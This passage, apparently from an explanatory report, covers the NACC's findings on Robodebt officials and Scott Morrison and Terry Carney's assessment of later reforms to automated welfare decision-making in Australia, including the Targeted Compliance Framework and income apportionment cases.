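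The other was that Wilson had deliberately withheld the instructions DSS gave its lawyers in 2014, which would have shown that the scheme had not changed. Kilgour doubted that this had hampered the Ombudsman. An appendix to the Ombudsman's draft report, dated 10 March 2017, had already concluded that no statute authorised averaging, for much the same reasons Carney gave. Kilgour found no explanation for the appendix's removal before publication.

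Kilgour said she would have referred both Withnell and Wilson to federal prosecutors if there had been enough admissible evidence. The possible offences were dishonestly influencing a public official, which carried up to five years in prison, and giving false or misleading information, which carried up to one. The NACC can compel witnesses to answer, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them in a criminal trial. Kilgour considered Withnell and Wilson's testimony to the Royal Commission admissible, but some of the most damaging admissions came only in her hearings. Without Wilson's concession about the missing advice, for example, a jury could reasonably doubt that Wilson had removed it.

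### The officials whom the NACC cleared

Halbert had suggested the false claim in the second reply. Kilgour accepted that this was an honest mistake. Halbert had taken over the matter only in late 2016, and nobody had told her how DSS came to drop its objection. She had reconstructed the history from old emails, which could reasonably give the impression that DHS had changed its plan.

The sealed chapter, as quoted in the NACC's report, alleged that in 2018 Musolino supported her advice to Renée Leon, by then head of DHS, with a legal principle she knew did not exist. Kilgour found no corrupt conduct by Musolino in either 2017 or 2018.

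In Campbell's case, the two inquiries drew different inferences from an incomplete record. DHS hired the consultants PwC in February 2017 to review the scheme. PwC had a 106-page draft by the end of May but never delivered the report, and DHS still paid the final invoice of $469,622. Neither organisation has a written record of why the report was not delivered. Holmes inferred that Campbell had stopped it because its account of the scheme's failings was damaging. Kilgour agreed that someone senior at DHS had probably stopped it, for fear that it would leak, but thought it was more likely to have been Golightly. Golightly was responsible for the contract and had tried more than once to influence the results, while Campbell denied on oath any involvement.

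Kilgour also thought Golightly was the more likely reason that in January 2017 DHS dropped its plan to get outside legal advice. Golightly had died and could not give her own account of either decision.

### Should Morrison have seen that the proposal was misleading?

The brief Morrison signed in February 2015 said that averaging needed new legislation, and Holmes faulted him for not asking why the Cabinet proposal said otherwise. The sealed chapter said the evidence "raises for consideration" whether he knew the proposal was misleading or dishonestly refrained from asking, but it did not find that he had been dishonest. Canberra Daily's report that she referred him "for knowingly allowing cabinet to be misled" overstates the chapter.

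New evidence explains only a small part of the disagreement. Holmes had rejected Morrison's testimony that officials told him averaging was an established practice. Witnesses later told Kilgour that DHS had long used averaging as a last resort, after a compliance officer had searched for better information. On the day the report appeared, Morrison (2026) said in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that the NACC's findings showed his testimony was not untrue. The findings make his testimony more plausible, but Kilgour expressly left open whether anyone had told Morrison about the practice before the Cabinet meeting.

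The two inquiries also applied different tests. Holmes relied on the Cabinet Handbook, which makes ministers fully responsible for the accuracy of the advice they bring to Cabinet. Kilgour asked whether Morrison had breached a personal obligation of honesty or good faith. A careless minister could fail Holmes's test and pass Kilgour's, so both findings about Morrison could be right.

But Kilgour went further and did not accept that Morrison "should have realised" the proposal was misleading. She reasoned that departments often disagreed early on and settled their differences before a proposal reached Cabinet. Ministers treated the final version as the department heads' guarantee that this had happened. The proposal was one of 51 in Morrison's portfolio that year, and the committee worked mainly from summaries by the Department of Finance. For Holmes, these procedures did not excuse a minister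 who had been told about a specific legal obstacle five weeks earlier and was responsible for administering the relevant law.

Holmes and Kilgour also disagreed about what would have happened if Morrison had asked. Holmes thought Wilson would have told him that DHS had apparently abandoned averaging. Kilgour thought the question would have gone through Pratt and Wilson to Kimber, and that Morrison would have been told that DSS now better understood how the scheme complied with the law. Kilgour's own findings weaken this argument. She thought Wilson probably still believed that averaging had been dropped, while Kimber knew that it had not. A question from the minister might have exposed that contradiction.

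Kilgour added that an experienced politician who suspected a deception would have spoken up, because the deception would probably have come out soon and damaged him. This argument is weak, since the government kept using averaging until late 2019.

Morrison welcomed the outcome as a rejection of a "false political narrative" and blamed officials for giving ministers wrong advice. Kilgour also blamed the departments, particularly DSS. She agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms and described the affair as serious maladministration, which she distinguished from corruption. She quoted the judge in the class action, who wrote in 2021 that between a stuff-up and a conspiracy "one should usually choose a stuff up". The Royal Commission began to collect the departments' internal documents more than a year later.

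### Objections to the outcome

Centrelink took $11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account in 2017. She called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". In *Australian Robodebt coverup deepens*, written for the World Socialist Web Site, Mike Head (2026) complained that everyone responsible had gone "scot-free". However, two officials were found to have engaged in serious corruption, though both had already retired and neither was charged.

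In *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families*, independent MP Kate Chaney (2026) called for "full transparency" about government decisions that affect people's lives, and for the immediate release of the sealed chapter. The NACC had held all its hearings in private. Its Act allows a public hearing only if the circumstances are exceptional and the hearing is in the public interest. Kilgour decided that a referral from a royal commission was not exceptional. She was also concerned that public testimony could prejudice later trials, harm people's reputations and spread misunderstandings about the case.

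The risk to later trials was a good reason for privacy while charges were still possible. Protecting reputations was a weaker reason for the six, because the Royal Commission had already questioned them in public. Private hearings also made it harder for outsiders to judge the dispute over Morrison, which depended partly on his credibility. Kilgour accepted his account after a private examination, although Holmes had rejected part of his evidence after he was questioned in public.

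## Carney's reading of the report and his lessons for automated government

When the Royal Commission reported in July 2023, Carney told The Canberra Times that he felt "vindicated", though he had thought the issue simple from the beginning. His name appears 118 times in the report. He found it "gratifying" that many officials had noticed his work and tried to do the right thing. He had always assumed that mid-ranking public servants shared his concerns, and he blamed other officials and politicians for squashing their efforts.

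By December he was confident enough to predict, in a piece for the University of Sydney, that the government's acceptance of the recommendations would "guarantee that another Robodebt cannot occur in future". Ministers were more cautious. They conceded in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) that the recommendations alone could not prevent a repeat, because so much depended on the culture set by the government of the day.

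Carney has become more pessimistic since his 2023 prediction. In a December 2025 lecture and a 2026 law review article, he argued that the reforms had repaired the remedies for individuals but could not contain an error affecting hundreds of thousands of people. He did not explain in either work why he had changed his mind. In the meantime, two more welfare scandals had come to light, as had several years of delay on automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software instead of a person to make government decisions.

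### What the government accepted and refused

The government accepted 49 recommendations in full and seven in principle, according to The Canberra Times' *Govt responds to robodebt royal commission*. Carney and some news reports count 57 recommendations rather than 56. The extra one is Holmes's call to repeal the section of the Freedom of Information Act that automatically exempts Cabinet documents from disclosure. The government classed this as a "closing observation", according to The Canberra Times' *Fine robodebt sentiments may not prevent a repeat*. It refused the change, saying ministers must be able to argue freely in private.

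Several of the accepted recommendations concerned the tribunal. Holmes wanted it to publish first-tier social security rulings that reached significant legal conclusions. She also wanted the government to revive the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that monitors how agencies make and review decisions. Both changes became law in 2024, in the legislation that replaced the AAT with the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART). The ART's president must now report systemic problems to ministers, departments and the Council, and a new Guidance and Appeals Panel can issue rulings that other tribunal members must consider. In 2025 parliament also required public servants to assist the Ombudsman, whose access to agency records it widened.

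Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, welcomes these changes and thinks they have stopped departments from hiding adverse rulings by not appealing them. But he notes that publicity now depends on the tribunal's willingness to publish its decisions. Second-tier hearings in social security cases were public in the AAT but no longer are. By the end of July 2025 the ART had published 104 social security decisions. It had finalised 4,358 such cases by the end of June, so it was publishing roughly one in forty.

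In Recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission called for a consistent legal framework for automated decision-making (ADM), with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departmental websites, and access for independent experts to business rules and algorithms. Carney accurately calls the wording of these safeguards "uncompromising", but the Commission recommended only that the Commonwealth "should consider" legislation. Recommendation 17.2, for a body to monitor and audit ADM, has the same qualification. The government could therefore accept both recommendations in full without promising a law or a regulator.

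Most of the other work is finished. A year after the government's response, Services Australia had implemented 25 of the 26 recommendations assigned to it, according to the Department of Social Services' *Reforms repairing Robodebt wreckage*. One exception is a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, which the government had accepted only in principle. After the corruption findings of March 2026, the Australian Greens complained in *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues* that the limit was still missing. Carney agrees that the government has largely completed the accountability reforms but doubts they would be enough.

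### How an imagined scheme would fare

To test the reforms, Carney imagines a new scheme with all of Robodebt's features except its illegality and, as a variant, a machine-learning system that promises similar savings. He removes the illegality because only a court case on a point of law ended Robodebt, and a lawful scheme with a blatant mathematical error might not be open to such a challenge.

Carney first asks whether people would know that the government was using automated decision-making (ADM). They might, but they would probably not learn how it worked. Even the lawyers who challenged Robodebt in the Federal Court did not know the finer details of its method. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require privacy policies to disclose certain uses of ADM. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make a decision that could significantly affect a person's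 rights or interests, or to do something "substantially and directly related to making" such a decision. Carney points out that the duty covers the use of a program but not how it works. Federal agencies must also publish transparency statements, but these have no standard form or common portal, and researchers who evaluated them in February 2026 found patchy compliance. A freedom of information request could confirm that an agency used ADM, but only if someone already suspected it. Details that appeared only in Cabinet documents would stay secret.

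Someone who did find out could seek free review, but only of a "decision". Under a 1990 High Court ruling, *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond*, that generally means the final outcome of a process and usually excludes the automated steps before it. During Robodebt, DHS also delayed or refused to make the final decisions that would have let people go to the tribunal.

Carney would widen the definition, within limits. He would include a tool that assigns unemployed people to a level of support, because the result affects their ability to meet the conditions of their payments. He would exclude a tool that only selects files for a fraud investigation, since human investigators also have to choose which cases to pursue. A regulator should still check such a tool for bias.

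The ART president's new power to refer systemic problems largely determines whether one ruling would help other people. A department must report to the Administrative Review Council within three months on its response to a referral. The president made the first referral in December 2024, over an error in how Centrelink allocated earnings, but the Council decided the following March not to hold an inquiry. Carney thinks the tribunal passed this test "with flying colours". The tribunal identified the problem quickly, but the case provides little evidence about whether a referral leads to a remedy.

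Carney is least confident that the government would act. The law requires a department to report on its response but does not guarantee that the department will fix the error. Ministers and officials may also want to protect savings. The British government left Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit, unchanged after adverse findings about a similar earnings problem because it considered the system too costly to rebuild.

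### One debt in 2,000

Carney calculates that only one in every 2,000 Robodebts, or 0.05 per cent, reached the AAT. The scheme raised 794,000 debts, so this amounts to:

794,000 × 0.0005 = 397

DHS had not labelled Robodebt cases in its records, so people had to search debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. The Royal Commission's larger count, about 545 tribunal decisions for and against averaging, would give a rate of about one in 1,460. On either figure, almost nobody reached the tribunal. Carney partly blames the requirement to complete an internal review first. The department allows itself 49 days for this review and sometimes takes much longer.

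He contrasts this trickle of appeals with the speed of the scheme, which at its peak raised 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had previously raised in a year. The comparison is somewhat loose, because in the Commission's overview the weekly figure refers to notices and the yearly figure to investigations. The 794,000 debts raised from mid-2015 to November 2019 average about 3,500 a week, still around nine times the old rate. At that average rate, a scheme would raise about 45,000 more debts in the three months that a department now has to answer a referral.

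Carney therefore concludes that reviewing cases individually cannot contain errors made on a mass scale. In his lecture he compared relying on individual appeals to fighting a plague of grasshoppers with a child's popgun. Each appeal requires a person to notice the mistake, complain and persist, while the software repeats the mistake automatically.

However, the low rate of appeals proves less than Carney suggests. He identified Robodebt's legal flaw in his first ruling, in March 2017, and a few hundred more cases did not make it clearer. The problem was that nobody was obliged to apply that ruling to everyone else, which the new referral powers at least begin to address. The number of appeals would matter more with a complex machine-learning system, whose errors might become visible only across many cases.

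### Two later failures

The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or fail to meet other conditions of their payments. A smartphone app shows their standing in green, orange or red. After a first breach, payments are normally suspended, then back-paid once the person complies. Repeated breaches can lead to reduced or cancelled payments.

In April 2022 parliament made cancellation discretionary, but the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations did not reprogram its system. The Ombudsman reported in August 2025 that the department had also taken ten months to pause the penalties after recognising the problem. Deloitte, which reviewed the framework, could not give an assurance that any aspect of it complied with the law.

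Carney cites Deloitte figures showing that, of the 641,135 people subject to the requirements in a single quarter, 192,915 received demerit points and 194,670 had payments suspended. Only about 50 people a quarter lost their payments permanently, but the Ombudsman warned that even a short suspension could be "catastrophic" for someone living below the poverty line. The advocacy group Economic Justice Australia estimated that another error had put about 310,000 people at risk of cancellation. The system counted their 28 days to reconnect with an employment services provider from the original failure, not from the first notice of that failure as the law required.

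The ART neither detected nor referred the unlawful cancellations. The department eventually paused them, and in December 2025 it promised that public servants would again take part in every decision on penalties. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported on 20 October that some of the most severe penalties would resume the following week. The department cited IT changes and better training, but advocates said it had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

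The other case, known as income apportionment, arose because a person's pay fortnight often overlaps two benefit fortnights. The law required Centrelink to count income in the benefit fortnight when the person first earned, derived or received it, but payslips seldom showed the earnings for each day. Between 2004 and 2020, Centrelink assumed when people had earned the money instead of asking employers. This led to at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments.

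An AAT panel ruled against this practice in August 2024. The Full Federal Court also found it unlawful, on different reasoning, but held that a 2020 amendment had validated the method from then on. The High Court dismissed an appeal in 2026. The government had already legislated in 2025 to validate the old calculations retrospectively, with an exception for Robodebt victims. It offered up to $600 a person in compensation, in a package that cost $286 million.

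Individual appeals would have done little for people whom Centrelink had underpaid. If a person challenges a payment rate more than 13 weeks after being told of it, a favourable decision usually applies only to the future. Most people also lacked the daily records needed to prove their case. Carney accepts that exact correction was impossible, and he credits the department with suspending debt recovery fairly promptly after the AAT ruling.

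### Open algorithms and regulation by harm

Carney wants the government to publish explanations of its automated decision-making in welfare services and to release the code on request. His main example is the Job Seeker Classification Instrument, a statistical model that assigns unemployed people to different levels of support. Its formula is secret, and no published data show how often it is wrong. People cannot appeal its result to the tribunal, although they must meet the obligations that come with it. In May 2026 the government announced that it would replace the instrument.

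Carney would not make an exception for commercial secrets. If no company will sell its software on those terms, he argues, the government should build its own, even at a higher cost. It should also renegotiate the contracts for existing systems within a reasonable time or replace the systems. He limits this absolute rule to welfare and similar services, and accepts that customs or commerce might need a more qualified one. He gives little attention to the risk that publishing the rules for fraud detection would help people evade them.

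Robodebt supports the case for openness, because any welfare lawyer could have seen the flaw in a published rule that spread annual income over fortnights. But Carney had explained the flaw in print by March 2018, and the government kept averaging income for another 20 months. Disclosure would have been of limited use without someone who could make the government stop.

This is why Carney also wants a regulator with enforcement powers. He particularly likes a proposal by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng for a body that would hear individual complaints and continually monitor whether systems worked as intended. He expects less from consulting welfare recipients in advance, because governments keep large savings measures secret until the budget. He suggests launching such measures as trials that can be changed in response to users' feedback. The Department of Finance would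 then have to accept that the savings may shrink. DHS piloted Robodebt in 2015, so a trial that couldn't be changed in this way would offer little protection.

Carney opposes regulating AI in welfare by tiers of risk, an approach in many proposals that applies the strictest rules to the highest tier. Each apportionment error was small and might have looked low-risk, but the errors accumulated over years and across a large population. He also doubts that officials can judge which losses are trivial to people with very little money, for whom an accusation of debt may itself be deeply hurtful. He would have regulators start from the harms people experience, and favours a list by the researcher Colin Watson and colleagues that includes the time and money people spend dealing with a system and their loss of control over their affairs.

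His apportionment example is a stronger objection to crude risk tiers than to risk assessment itself. An assessor who multiplied a small error by the number of people and fortnights affected would have rated the system dangerous. A regulator with limited staff would also need some way to decide which systems to examine first, and could only estimate a system's harm before it was in use.

### Was automation to blame?

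Carney writes that it was "a stretch" to call Robodebt ADM at all. He says it did little more than automate an existing data match by removing the human investigation. Elsewhere in the article, however, he treats Robodebt as ADM because it removed human decision-makers. His definition covers software that effectively replaces human judgement, but not software that only assists it.

Robodebt shows how hard it is to separate automated decisions from human ones. From 2017 a compliance officer handled each case, so a law covering only decisions made without human involvement could have missed the scheme for most of the time it ran.

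Paul Henman, a researcher on digital government whose 2025 article Carney cites, argues that Robodebt was not a "techno-failure" and stresses a public service culture that was too eager to please ministers. The Royal Commission's evidence that officials concealed legal advice strongly supports him, because a more accurate algorithm would not have stopped them from concealing it. Carney largely agrees about the causes. He attributes the scheme to savings targets and a politicised public service, and draws on Jacob Priergaard's work on the budget process. Priergaard argues that DHS, which could not change welfare policy, could find savings mainly by making its services more efficient or pursuing more debts.

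Without automation, though, the same culture could not have produced 794,000 debts. Rules for ADM could therefore limit the harm from another bad policy, even if they did not remove the pressure to adopt one.

### The promised framework

The government has been slow to produce those rules. The Attorney-General's Department issued a consultation paper in November 2024, which Carney criticises for ignoring monitoring and enforcement. In December 2025 the government abandoned its plans for a separate AI law. It established an AI Safety Institute in 2026, but the institute's enforcement powers are unclear.

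In July 2026 the government promised a framework, led by the attorney-general, to regulate automated decision-making in federal agencies, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* also reported. Carolino's *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care as AI safety priorities* (2026) includes the framework among several AI safety priorities. Carney thought the announcement contained too little detail to justify real optimism.

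Chaney, the independent MP who had called for stronger regulation after the corruption findings in March, introduced her own bill on 7 September. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page, the bill would require agencies to explain automated decisions to the people affected and keep humans accountable for them. It would also generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements. But it would apply stronger controls to high-risk uses, and Carney opposes grading controls by risk in welfare.
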